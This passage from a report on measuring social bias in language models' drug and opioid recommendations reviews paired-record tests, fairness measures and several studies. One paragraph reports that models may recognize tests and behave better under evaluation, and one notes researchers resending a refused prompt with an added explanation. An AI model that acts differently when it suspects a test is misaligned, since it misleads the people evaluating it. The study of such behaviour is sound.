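Young and Matthews calculate the minimum detectable difference as 2.80 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of pairs. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. In the example, s is about 0.42 and n is 200, so the minimum is about 8 points. The test would usually miss a true difference of 4 points. To argue that insurance makes no important difference, the hospital would have to choose a margin in advance, say 3 points, and show that the whole confidence interval falls within it.

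Researchers often test many details, drugs and models, so some differences will appear by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had a p-value below 0.05. If race and sex had no effect, one would expect up to about 69. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, left none of the 25 when they applied it to the whole study. The Holm correction, which they applied to groups of seven comparisons, left six. The result can therefore depend on how researchers group the comparisons, so they should choose the groups before they see the data.

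### Comparing whole drug lists

A social detail might change several drugs, each too rarely to show up alone. One way to measure the total change is the Jaccard index, used here to compare the software's lists for the two versions of a record instead of its list with the doctor's. Take these two lists for the same patient:

- Private insurance: metformin, lisinopril, atorvastatin, semaglutide
- Medicaid: metformin, lisinopril, atorvastatin, glipizide

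The two lists share three drugs out of five, so their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, which is 0.4 less than a perfect match. But suppose that repeat runs of the same record overlap by only 0.85 on average, because five pairs in eight match exactly and the other three differ in one drug. The lists then differ by 0.15 even when the record hasn't changed. If the private and Medicaid lists overlap by 0.6 on average, only 0.25 of the 0.4 difference can be attributed to insurance.

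This subtraction works only for averages over many runs. A single overlap of 0.6 doesn't show that changing the record affected the recommendations, because three in eight pairs of runs on an unchanged record also score 0.6. The hospital should also rerun both versions of the record, since the model may be less consistent for one than for the other.

Repeat runs can differ far more than this. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same 50 tasks, such as ordering a test or a drug, in a simulated record system and ran each task five times. Among tasks that led to any order, the share of paired runs with different orders ranged from 8% to 78%, depending on the model and temperature. The researchers had to define when two orders count as the same. A test of drug lists needs a similar rule. For example, a rule that ignores dose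 would treat furosemide 20 mg and furosemide 40 mg as a match.

The Jaccard index also gives every drug equal weight. If the Medicaid list left out semaglutide, the overlap would be 3/4, or 0.75. If it instead replaced atorvastatin with a similar statin, the overlap would be lower, at 0.6, although the patient would probably be better off than without semaglutide. Researchers should therefore report which drugs patients gained and lost, and whether one group's lists were shorter.

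### Group measures on real patients

Researchers can also compare recommendations for real patients without inventing any records. Two common measures are

- Demographic parity: P(R = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a
- Equal opportunity: P(R = 1 | N = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a

Here R = 1 means the software recommends the drug, A is the patient's group, and N = 1 means the patient needs the drug. Demographic parity compares all patients across groups, while equal opportunity compares only those who need the drug.

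These measures include the effects of addresses, the wording of notes and any other proxy, as well as differences in illness. Suppose metformin suits 90 of 100 privately insured patients but only 75 of 100 on Medicaid, because more of the Medicaid patients have severe kidney damage. Software that recommends metformin to exactly these patients violates demographic parity by 15 percentage points. It could achieve parity by withholding the drug from 15 privately insured patients who would benefit.

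Equal opportunity avoids this problem if researchers know who needs the drug, but hospital records usually show only who received it. If researchers treat a prescription as proof of need, the calculation excludes a Medicaid patient whose doctor wrongly withheld the drug, and this label bias hides the disparity.

Paired tests and group measures work best together. If a system recommends a drug less often for real Medicaid patients, but changing the insurance entry has no effect, the cause could be differences in illness or a proxy for insurance that stayed the same in both versions of the record.

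### Threats to validity

Changing several details at once makes the cause of a difference unclear. In a small pilot for *Instability Floors*, one version of a record described a Black woman on Medicaid. Six of the 24 decisions about her differed from those for the comparison patient, and five differed when the researchers reran an identical record. Even if the first number had been larger, the researchers could not have told whether her race, sex or insurance was the cause. Testing every combination solves this problem. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, argue from French patient records that studies of one factor at a time often overlook how factors interact. For example, Medicaid might affect recommendations for Black patients more than for White ones.

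A second detail can also change by accident. In the same pilot, the first prescribing request for the comparison patient was refused, so the researchers sent it again with an added explanation that the cases were invented. Advice to be cautious with controlled substances changed in three of four cases for the Black woman on Medicaid, but the researchers discarded this apparent effect because the prompts no longer matched.

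The results also depend on the model's instructions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test with instructions to consider only clinical severity and ignore race, language, insurance and housing. Any change in output that remains is hard to defend, but a system without this instruction might respond more strongly. If the prompt instead includes an instruction to fit treatment to the patient's social situation, a switch to a cheaper drug may only show that the model followed it. The most useful test has the same instructions as the system that doctors use.

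Labels such as "low-income patient" seldom appear in real notes, and models may respond differently to more natural clues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit label, and measured how the clue changed each answer. The changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the type of clue was the same, but the changes for users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 when the type of clue differed. The direction of the racial gap sometimes depended on the clue too. The study didn't test housing, but "homeless" and "has slept at his cousin's since March" could easily have different effects.

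Using only one name to represent a group can also give misleading results. In one model that Young and Matthews tested, other patients' pain ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Both names represented a White man, so a study that used only Greg Baker would have exaggerated the difference between groups.

Synthetic cases make it easy to control every word, but they may be tidier than real ones. Young and Matthews drafted their first set of six cases with Claude, and no clinician reviewed them, but a clinician wrote the 50 cases in their second set. Editing real records can create contradictions, for example if a researcher changes "Medicaid" to "private insurance" but leaves in a social worker's note about the Medicaid application.

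Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced ones often can. *Value Leakage* (2026), which uses "leakage" to mean a model's own values influencing its answers, found that adding a notice that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. The task was a bet involving donations, so the effect on medical advice is unknown. Researchers could add the same notice to some of their paired cases. If the notice narrows the gap between groups, a small gap in the original test may be partly due to models that recognized the test.

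### Changing tone and formatting

Most paired tests state the patient's identity or imply it with a name. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, mainly changed how patients wrote. They made nine kinds of edits to synthetic cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and to real posts from a medical forum. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender. The others made the language uncertain or dramatic, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text in all lowercase or all capitals. Typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience with computers, so the test could reveal a social effect without mentioning language or education.

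The researchers gave each version to four models, including GPT-4, three times. They recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or receive resources such as tests. They compared how often this advice changed after an edit with how often it changed between repeat runs of the original text. On average, the advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after an edit. The difference was largest for dramatic language (12.9 points) and smallest for capitals (5.4).

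Many of the changes reduced care. The share of cases in which a model switched to advising a patient to manage at home rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The formatting results are the most convincing because extra spaces contain no clinical information, yet they changed advice about managing at home 6.4 points more often than a repeat run did. Dramatic or uncertain language can contain clinical information, since a patient who doubts that he had chest pain is giving a different history. A small LLM, Llama 3 8B, also produced the dramatic, uncertain and gender-edited versions, and it may have changed more than it should have. The same model classified the answers, though the researchers checked its work by hand.

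The study didn't measure drug choice, and its models date from 2023 and 2024. A medication version would make the same edits and compare the resulting drug recommendations. It would be especially relevant to chatbots that patients write to directly.

### Testing teams of models

Some clinical systems use several LLM "agents" that discuss a case before one gives the final answer. In *Disparity Laundering* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and Yang tested whether this discussion removes racial bias. Their main outcome was triage, the decision about how urgently to see an emergency patient, not drug choice.

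The researchers took 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC and inserted one word stating the patient's race. Five copies of the same model assessed each version, exchanged assessments twice and passed their answers to a final step that made the decision. The researchers repeated this with five models and four patterns of communication. In one pattern, every copy could read all the others' answers, while in another, each could read only the previous copy's.

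Before any discussion, changing the race from White to Black altered the triage level in 6% to 11% of assessments. Random variation probably caused some of these changes, but it can't easily explain their direction. With Llama, the Black version received the more urgent level in 99 cases and the White version in 11.

After discussion, the team still treated the Black version as more urgent on average in all 20 combinations, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. That is equivalent to moving two to seven patients in 100 up by one level. The 20 results aren't independent, because they come from the same cases, but the agreement across five models is still persuasive. The claim that some patterns of communication amplify the bias is weaker, since in one example the gap grew only from 0.044 to 0.047.

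One case shows how discussion can hide a disagreement. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure and a history of cardiac arrest. When the record described him as White, all five agents chose level 3. When it described him as Black, three chose the more urgent level 2, and the other two chose level 3 but switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. Both final decisions were unanimous, so someone who saw only one version would have had no reason to suspect bias.

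Checking accuracy by race wouldn't reveal the problem either. On the 60 cases with a known triage level, the average error for the Black and White versions differed by less than 0.05 of a level in every combination. Average error ignores direction, so a decision one level more urgent than it should be counts the same as a decision one level less urgent. In a rerun with two of the models, Wang and colleagues also found no mention of race in the 1,983 explanations the agents gave for decisions that differed between versions.

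Removing race from the final step's input barely changed the gap, because the agents' earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. Telling each agent to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave each agent a version of the record with a different race or none, and let the agents read one another's answers. By the last round, the difference between the agents that saw the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the original team's gap. But simply removing race from every agent's input eliminated the gap with little change in accuracy.

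The study provides little evidence on drugs. The agents also rated how strong a painkiller the patient needed, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average difference between the Black and White versions was at most 0.017.

Researchers could also use this method on a drug recommender with several parts by running the whole system on each version of the record and comparing the final lists. If the system first searches for similar patients and then uses an LLM to choose drugs, as Chung and colleagues' system does, researchers would need to change the social detail before the search to capture any effect on which patients it finds.

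## Opioid recommendations by language models

Counterfactual tests of opioid recommendations are hard to interpret because patients can be harmed by too little pain relief or too much. Doctors have made both mistakes, often with different groups of patients. When changing a social detail shifts an LLM's recommendation, the new recommendation could repeat an old error or partly correct one.

### The Mount Sinai pain study

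*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten LLMs on 1,000 invented patients with acute pain. *Nature Health* published a journal version in 2026. The same team, at Mount Sinai in New York, has run a similar test on emergency decisions, which Mount Sinai describes in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cases from examples by two physicians, who then checked every batch. Half the patients had cancer pain, for example from tumors that had spread to the bones. The others had problems such as appendicitis, kidney stones and injuries. Each case included a diagnosis, vital signs, a description of the pain and the patient's own rating of it, which averaged 6.4 out of 10.

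The researchers made 34 versions of each case. The control version used only the word "patient" for the person, and the others added one or more labels for race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income, employment or housing. The models answered ten questions about each version. In one, they chose among eight treatment categories, from no medication to high-dose opioids. Other questions covered the severity of the pain, the risk of addiction and the follow-up the patient needed.

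Ten models answered ten questions about each of 34,000 records, giving 3.4 million answers. Only a tenth of these concern the choice of painkiller, so each group's opioid rate is based on 5,000 answers for non-cancer pain and 5,000 for cancer pain. The total also means that each model answered each question about each record only once, so the study can't show how often the models would have answered differently if asked again about the same record.

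These are the results for non-cancer pain. The counts and the raw odds ratios follow from the percentages in the preprint.

| Label | Opioid recommended | Answers out of 5,000 | Raw OR | OR in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 37.7% | 1,885 | 1 | 1 |
| Black and unhoused | 41.0% | 2,049 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| Low-income | 36.2% | 1,811 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Middle-income | 35.7% | 1,786 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

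The models recommended opioids for about 3 more patients in every 100 when the label was "Black and unhoused", and for 1 to 2 fewer when it was "low-income". If the answers were independent, random variation would typically shift the difference between two groups by about 50 answers. The Black unhoused group's 164 extra recommendations are hard to explain by chance. The low-income group's shortfall of 74 is easier to explain by chance, but it is statistically significant in the preprint's analysis, which accounts for differences between cases (p = 0.005).

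Housing had a much larger effect than race. The OR was 1.64 for unhoused patients with no stated race, 1.61 for White unhoused patients and 1.73 for Black unhoused patients. Omar and colleagues conclude that LLMs recommend significantly more opioids to Black people, but every opioid OR they give for Black patients in the text also involves housing, sexual orientation or gender identity. For example, the OR was 1.31 for Black gay or lesbian patients and 1.21 for White gay or lesbian patients.

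The income results are harder to interpret. Middle-income patients received even fewer opioids than low-income patients. The researchers suggest that the models associate low income with drug misuse and so withhold opioids, but this doesn't explain the middle-income result. Price doesn't explain it either, because it should matter less to middle-income patients than to poor ones.

### Why the odds ratio is 1.73 and not 1.15

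An OR of 1.73 suggests a much bigger effect than 3 patients in 100. The raw rates give odds of 0.694 for Black unhoused patients and 0.605 for the control, and dividing one by the other gives 1.15. The higher figure comes from a mixed-effects model, which compares each case with other versions of the same case. In its simplest form, the model is

log(odds of an opioid) = bᵢ + β

Here bᵢ is the baseline for case i, which is high for a broken thigh bone and low for a mild sprain. β is the effect of the label, and the OR is e^β.

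Suppose that, out of 100 cases, 25 are so severe that the models always recommend an opioid, and 50 are so mild that the models never recommend one. The other 25 are borderline, with a 50% chance of an opioid. The overall rate is 25 + 12.5 = 37.5%. If the label "Black and unhoused" multiplies the odds in the borderline cases by 1.73, their chance of an opioid rises from 50% to 63.4%, and the overall rate becomes 25 + 15.8 = 40.8%. The raw OR is only 1.15, because the label doesn't change the recommendation in the other 75 cases.

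These invented numbers are close to the real ones. If a wide spread between clear and borderline cases causes the gap, it should shrink every label's effect by a similar factor. The published figures fit this explanation, since the logarithm of the preprint's OR is 4.0 times that of the raw OR for Black unhoused patients and 3.9 times for both low-income and middle-income patients.

The same problem affects the preprint's most dramatic figure, an OR of about 111 for cancer compared with non-cancer pain. In the control group, the opioid rate was 37.7% for non-cancer pain and 79.5% for cancer pain, which gives a raw OR of 6.4.

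A hospital that wants to know how many prescriptions might change should use the percentage-point difference, but that figure understates the effect on patients whose treatment is in doubt. In the example, the label raises a borderline patient's chance of an opioid by 13 points and has no effect for someone with a badly broken leg.

### Cancer pain and the 90% claim

The models recommended opioids for 84.8% of Black unhoused patients with cancer pain, 5.3 percentage points more than for the control. Omar and colleagues report that most gaps narrowed somewhat in cancer cases, but this one widened from 3.3 to 5.3 points.

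Their evidence that the gaps narrow in cancer cases comes from interaction terms. Multiplying a label's odds ratio (OR) in non-cancer cases by its interaction term gives its OR in cancer cases. For Black transgender women, this is 1.28 × 0.78 = 1.00, so the gap disappeared. For White transgender men, it is 1.21 × 0.78 = 0.94, slightly below the cancer control.

According to the preprint's abstract, opioid recommendations for marginalized groups sometimes exceeded 90% in cancer cases, but the highest opioid rate in the summary table is 84.8%, for Black unhoused patients. The table's only figure of 90% is the share of unhoused cancer patients whose pain the models attributed partly to psychological stress. The table averages all ten models, so individual models may have exceeded 90%, but the preprint's main text includes no such result. Leyfman, an oncologist, repeated the abstract's claim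 in a social media post about the journal version, *Socio-demographic gaps in pain management guided by large language models*.

### What the risk score measures

The models also rated unhoused patients as riskier. Omar and colleagues combined three ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 10:

Risk = (addiction risk + drug-seeking risk + (10 − compliance)) / 3

For the non-cancer control, this gives (3.38 + 2.54 + (10 − 7.39)) / 3 = 2.84. The score was 4.27 for unhoused patients and 2.52 for high-income patients, the lowest of any group.

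The models rated unhoused patients as less likely to follow treatment, which accounts for about 64% of the increase in their total. Their compliance rating was 4.66, so the last term rose from 2.61 to 5.34. The addiction and drug-seeking ratings together account for the rest of the increase.

The effect of race on the risk score depended on whether the label mentioned housing. Without a housing label, Black men scored 0.07 points above the control and White patients 0.09 points below it. But being unhoused raised the score by 1.45 points when no race was stated, 1.40 for White patients and 1.19 for Black patients.

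The study's largest effect was on how the models explained the pain. They judged that psychological stress affected the pain in 49% of control cases and 84% of cases with a Black unhoused patient. A doctor who read that assessment might take the patient's physical complaint less seriously, even if the model recommended a stronger drug.

By contrast, the models rated pain severity almost identically across groups. The researchers take this as evidence that differences in perceived pain don't explain the opioid results. This evidence is weak because the cases included the patient's own rating, and the models in the pilot by Young and Matthews usually copied that number.

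### The null result from Mass General Brigham

In an earlier study, from 2024, Young and colleagues (not the Young of Young and Matthews) took 40 real notes from MIMIC-IV about patients with headache or abdominal, back or musculoskeletal pain. They wrote 12 versions of each, covering every combination of race or ethnicity and sex, and gave all 480 to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that the opioid treatment the models suggested did not differ by race or sex. The hospital group, where the researchers work, thinks such models could reduce bias in pain care.

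The Mass General Brigham study doesn't contradict the Mount Sinai study, because its notes differed only in race and sex. It didn't test the effects of income or homelessness, and homelessness had the largest effects on opioid recommendations in the Mount Sinai study.

The study was also too small to rule out modest racial differences. Its 480 records included 80 for each of the six racial or ethnic groups per model. If half of the patients receive a strong opioid, an analysis that treats two groups of 80 as separate samples has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points. Detecting the 3.3-point difference at Mount Sinai would take about 3,500 records per group. The study could easily have missed even a disparity as large as the one between Black and White patients in US emergency departments, which is roughly 12 points. Young and Matthews similarly criticize the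 study for not measuring the models' random variation, without which nobody knows how small a difference it could have found.

Another possible explanation is that real notes contain more clinical detail than invented cases, so a demographic label has less influence. But *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) reports that changing the demographic label in MIMIC-IV case reports still shifted GPT-4o's recommendations, with a 90% "bias rate". Although this check wasn't specific to opioids, it suggests that real notes alone don't protect against bias.

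### Tests on newer models

Two studies from November 2026 used Q-Pain, a set of pain cases that a clinician wrote in 2021 to test for bias by race and sex. When Q-Pain's creators tested GPT-3, its average probability of refusing treatment was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men.

Asking a language model whether it would prescribe an opioid, yes or no, no longer reveals much about bias. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on the ten open Q-Pain cases about pain after surgery. The models answered yes almost every time, whoever the patient was.

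The researchers therefore looked at how much the models prescribed. In the original cases, the choice is between a one-week and a four-week supply, and the clinician's answer is always one week. GPT-5.4 chose one week in 86% of cases. When the researchers added a two-week option and "none of the above", that share fell to 59%, although nothing about the patients had changed. GPT-4.1-mini's share fell from 100% to 67.5%.

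Race and sex had much less effect. With the extra options, GPT-4.1-mini lengthened the supply for 8 of the 20 White patients and 6 of the 20 patients in each other racial group, a difference that chance could easily explain. After the researchers added medical details such as schizophrenia or previous opioid use, only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, showed significant demographic differences.

Because the models are sensitive to answer options, a different set of categories in the Mount Sinai study might have produced a control rate well above or below 37.7% and made more or fewer cases borderline. These changes could also alter the gap between housed and unhoused patients.

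Young and Matthews tested more models on 50 Q-Pain cases. Six differences were statistically significant only under their narrower correction for multiple comparisons, and all six favored Black patients. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men, and to Black women 10.0 points more often. The other four differences were higher ratings of Black patients' pain. These differences are at least in the same direction as the Mount Sinai results, and opposite to the usual disparity in US emergency care.

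The choice of model affected recommendations far more than the patient's race did. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% with Gemma 3 12B to 93% with Llama 3.2 3B. A hospital that switched models could therefore see a much larger change in its prescriptions than any racial difference in the study.

These findings don't rule out smaller differences. Young and Matthews could show that the difference in opioid offers was within 5 percentage points in only 170 of 238 comparisons, so an effect as large as Mount Sinai's 3.3 points remains possible in many comparisons.

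Results from other areas of medicine are mixed. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) tested three models on dental X-rays with and without demographic labels. Pain advice changed in none of 7,050 comparisons with GPT-5.4, 7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet the invasiveness of GPT-5.4's recommended treatment changed in 8.2% of comparisons, so stable pain advice doesn't mean a model ignores the labels. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that social and demographic labels affected GPT-5's decisions in emergency cases at least as much as GPT-4o's.

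Neither Q-Pain study varied the patient's housing or income, so the strongest evidence that these details affect opioid recommendations still comes from tests of models available by early 2025.

### Whether more opioids mean better care

The Mount Sinai study can't show whether unhoused patients got better or worse recommendations, because it has no correct answers to compare them with. Omar and colleagues used the control version as their baseline to avoid needing any. If the models undertreated the control patients, a higher opioid rate could be an improvement. An opioid would help someone with kidney stone pain that ibuprofen hadn't relieved, but could harm someone with a minor back strain.

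The researchers suspect overtreatment. They point out that the models recommended opioids in about 80% of control cases with cancer, while other research found that 46% to 49% of newly diagnosed cancer patients received an opioid prescription within two years. This comparison is poor because many newly diagnosed patients have little pain, whereas everyone in the Mount Sinai cancer cases had acute pain, with an average rating of 6.4.

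Their stronger argument is that the models gave more opioids to the patients they rated as most at risk of addiction. If those ratings were justified, one would expect more caution, and if they weren't, the models were stereotyping. But caution doesn't have to mean withholding the drug. *Things We Do for No Reason* (2026), an article by South, Calcaterra, Martin and colleagues in the *Journal of Hospital Medicine*, lists withholding opioids from people with acute pain and opioid addiction as an unjustified practice. If a known addiction doesn't justify leaving acute pain untreated, neither does a slightly higher risk rating based on housing.

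A patient can also have both a high need for opioids and a high risk of harm from them. *Collaborative Management of Opioid Use Disorder and Cancer Care in a Patient* (2026) describes an unhoused woman with opioid addiction who had pain from cancer, surgery and frostbite. Specialists in addiction, palliative care and psychiatry treated her together. For a patient like her, a recommendation should cover which opioid to use, how much to give her at a time, where she can store it safely and who will see her next.

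Omar and colleagues argue that this kind of support was missing, because unhoused patients' higher opioid rates did not come with a matching increase in monitoring. Their monitoring score is a poor test of that because it averages the number of treatment days, the number of follow-up visits and a monitoring level from 1 to 5, so a longer course of drugs counts as closer monitoring. Unemployed patients had the highest score for non-cancer pain, 4.71 compared with 4.42 for the control. Longer treatment accounts for 0.84 of the 0.87 difference in the sum of the three numbers, and the models barely changed these patients' follow-up.

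Reporting follow-up visits and addiction treatment separately would be more useful. The treatment figure matters because unhoused people are already less likely to receive addiction medication. *Association between housing status and mental health and substance use severity* studied 797 people with opioid addiction and depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. In the previous 30 days, 58.7% of unhoused participants had a prescription for addiction medication, compared with 77.8% of those with stable housing. An LLM that recommends more painkillers for unhoused patients without addressing this gap could add to their risk.

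The change for unhoused patients is undetermined at best. Sleeping outdoors could make pain harder to manage, for instance by keeping a patient from resting an injured leg, but the label alone doesn't establish that. The reduction for low-income patients looks more clearly like leakage. Income doesn't affect how much a kidney stone hurts, and the even larger reduction for middle-income patients makes a practical reason such as cost unlikely.

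Clinicians could resolve much of the uncertainty with a blind review of the cases in which the label changed the drug. The review would need to include changes in both directions, because a net increase of 164 opioid recommendations could mean that 164 patients gained one and none lost one, or that 400 gained one and 236 lost one. In the second case, the label would have altered treatment for 636 patients, nearly four times the published difference.

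## Other drug decisions by language models

Outside pain care, few studies have measured whether an LLM recommends a different drug when a patient's housing, income or insurance changes. Most measure a judgment made before or alongside the prescription, such as whether the patient is likely to have a side effect or should go to another hospital. These judgments can affect treatment, but a change in them is weaker evidence of leakage than a change in the drug itself.

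### Predicted side effects

A doctor may avoid a drug if software predicts that it will harm the patient. Liu, Zhang and Bala (*Robust or Suggestible?*, 2025) tested whether LLMs' predictions depend on the patient's social circumstances. They took 1,000 reports about adults with cancer from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected side effects. Each report listed the patient's age, sex and weight, the disease, a drug and one event, such as hair loss. They added one of 25 personas, such as "a homeowner" or "an uninsured person", and asked the LLMs whether the event would happen.

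Two models answered, GPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small model adapted to medical text. They did so in the role of a general practitioner, a specialist or the patient. These are the shares of cases in which they predicted the event as general practitioners:

| Persona | GPT-4o | Bio-Medical-Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| In temporary housing | 57.4% | 70.4% |
| Renter | 58.9% | 60.8% |
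| Homeowner | 51.8% | 50.1% |
| Uninsured | 58.1% | 66.9% |
| Publicly insured | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| Privately insured | 49.6% | 49.1% |

The paper presents these figures as accuracy, but every event had occurred, so "yes" was always the correct answer and accuracy is the share of yes answers. A program that predicted harm every time would score 100%. GPT-4o's higher score for homeless patients therefore doesn't show that it predicted their risks better. Testing that would also require patients who took the same drugs without having the side effect, and a database of suspected side effects doesn't include them.

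The prompt makes the gaps even harder to interpret. The researchers told the model that the answer without any persona was "Yes", then instructed it to incorporate the persona and re-evaluate "strictly based on the updated context". The model could therefore only keep an answer or change it to "No". GPT-4o changed it in 23.7% of cases for homeless patients and 48.2% for homeowners. Homelessness thus lowered the predicted risk from the starting point, but by less than owning a home did.

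A hospital's software is unlikely to include such an instruction, so the gaps probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use. The study is better evidence of the associations that models draw on when someone asks them to use a social detail. One of GPT-4o's explanations, "Homelessness may increase overdose risk," is at least possible. Liu, Zhang and Bala treat every persona as clinically irrelevant, but sleeping in a crowded shelter could expose someone to infections during chemotherapy. Another explanation in the paper, which linked hair loss from cancer treatment to being a high school graduate, is much harder to defend.

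Small differences in wording also had large effects. In the patient's role, GPT-4o predicted the event in 77.0% of cases with the label "Christian" and 56.3% with "Religious", although the two labels overlap. This gap is almost as large as the one between homeless patients and homeowners, so part of the housing gap may also come from wording.

The explanations poorly reflected what changed the answers. For patients who hadn't finished high school, GPT-4o in the general practitioner's role mentioned education in only 0.3% of its explanations, yet it changed its answer to no in 40.2% of cases. Some of this mismatch may come from how the researchers counted mentions. The mention rate was 15.8% for high school graduates, which suggests that the count missed paraphrases such as "less education".

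If doctors relied on these predictions, a homeless patient might lose an effective cancer drug because the risk looked too high, while a homeowner might take the same drug without a warning. Liu, Zhang and Bala didn't test whether the predictions would change a prescription.

### Medication reviews

The English medication review study is the only one in this section to run an LLM on the full coded records of real patients. Normand and colleagues tested for ethnic bias by inserting a single line into each record describing the patient as White, Asian or Black. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed each version three times. A second LLM scored each review from 0 to 1 by comparing the problems and remedies in it with an expert clinician's judgments.

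The average scores were 0.472 for White patients, 0.474 for Asian patients and 0.471 for Black patients (p = 0.976). If the three sets of scores are treated as separate samples, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.05 and could have missed a smaller one. For comparison, switching to a smaller version of the same model lowered the score by 0.125.

Reviews can get equal scores even when they give patients different advice. Suppose a man takes two drugs that together can cause bleeding. The model recommends stopping the first drug for one version of his record and the second drug for the other. If the clinician considers both remedies partly correct, both reviews get the same score, although the man would be left taking a different drug in each case.

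The researchers could check for such changes by comparing the recommended drugs directly, but they would need many repeat runs. When they ran unchanged records ten times, the gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55. The scoring was much more consistent, so most of this variation came from the reviews.

A system can also treat groups equally because it takes little account of anyone's circumstances. Of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues identified, 153 involved context rather than wrong medical facts. For example, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, without accounting for the good reasons she and her doctors might have had to stop. A model with this weakness might give a man in a hostel the same advice as a homeowner,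 though it could be useless to him.

The study didn't vary housing, income or any other social determinant. These would have been relevant in the region it covered, Cheshire and Merseyside, where 26.6% of adults live in areas in the most deprived tenth in England. The records contained only coded entries, not clinicians' notes, so a model would have had little information about a patient's circumstances unless the researchers added it.

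### Treatment plans from Chinese models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, varied patients' income, education and insurance. They gave three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, 19 teaching cases about complaints such as chest pain, headache and cough. Each case had 32 versions, covering every combination of two sexes, two ethnic categories, two education levels, two income levels, and being insured or uninsured. Each model answered every version 25 times, for a total of 45,600 responses.

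In this design, half of the responses concern insured patients and half concern uninsured ones, with the same mix of cases, incomes and other details in each half. The researchers can therefore use all 45,600 responses to estimate the effect of insurance, and use them all again to estimate the effect of income.

The models recommended sending patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often when they were uninsured than when they were insured. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 19 cases and came mainly from Qwen. Low income raised the referral rate by only 0.8 points. Education had no consistent effect on referrals, and none of the five characteristics significantly affected how often the models recommended advanced imaging.

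The researchers interpret the extra referrals as a possible refusal to treat patients who might not be able to pay, which they say reflects economic realities in Chinese health care. A referral could also help an uninsured patient, for example if the other hospital charges less. The referral rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Changes in diagnosis could have a greater effect on which drugs patients receive. In a panic attack case, Qwen included the correct diagnosis among its top three for 98.3% of patients with a primary school education but only 30.8% of those with a university education. A doctor who followed the wrong diagnosis might treat the patient's heart instead of the anxiety. This gap disadvantaged the more educated patients, so a researcher who looked only for worse treatment of poor or less educated people could have missed it.

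The models also listed next steps in treatment, but the published analysis of those steps covers imaging and referrals, not drugs. The closest result comes from a separate set of eight cases, in which the models rated their agreement with statements about a patient's needs on a scale from 1 to 5. In two cases, they agreed more strongly with statements about pain treatment when the patient was male (average ratings of 4.25 versus 4.12 in one case and 3.24 versus 3.07 in the other). According to the abstract, the models were more likely to recommend pain medication for men, which is a strong claim to base on differences of less than 0.2 points.

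### Treatment plans for a child with asthma

*Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models changed the wording and practical advice in a treatment plan according to the patient's name and address. The study tested seven chatbots in March 2026, including versions of GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3. The patient was a five-year-old boy who still had symptoms at night despite using a low-dose steroid inhaler. He was named either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington and lived in either Palo Alto, a wealthy city in California, or Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. Each chatbot wrote 20 plans for each of the four combinations, 560 in all.

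| Patient | Cost-related terms per 1,000 words | Plans that recommended a social worker or similar helper |
|---|---|---|
| Liam, Palo Alto | 2.00 | 27.9% |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 2.94 | 45.7% |
| Liam, Indianola | 4.73 | 70.7% |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 5.54 | 77.9% |

The effect of the address is partly reasonable, because Indianola is farther from children's specialists and a family there is more likely to need help with travel and appointments. The researchers warn that the two towns differ in many ways and that more attention to cost isn't necessarily bias.

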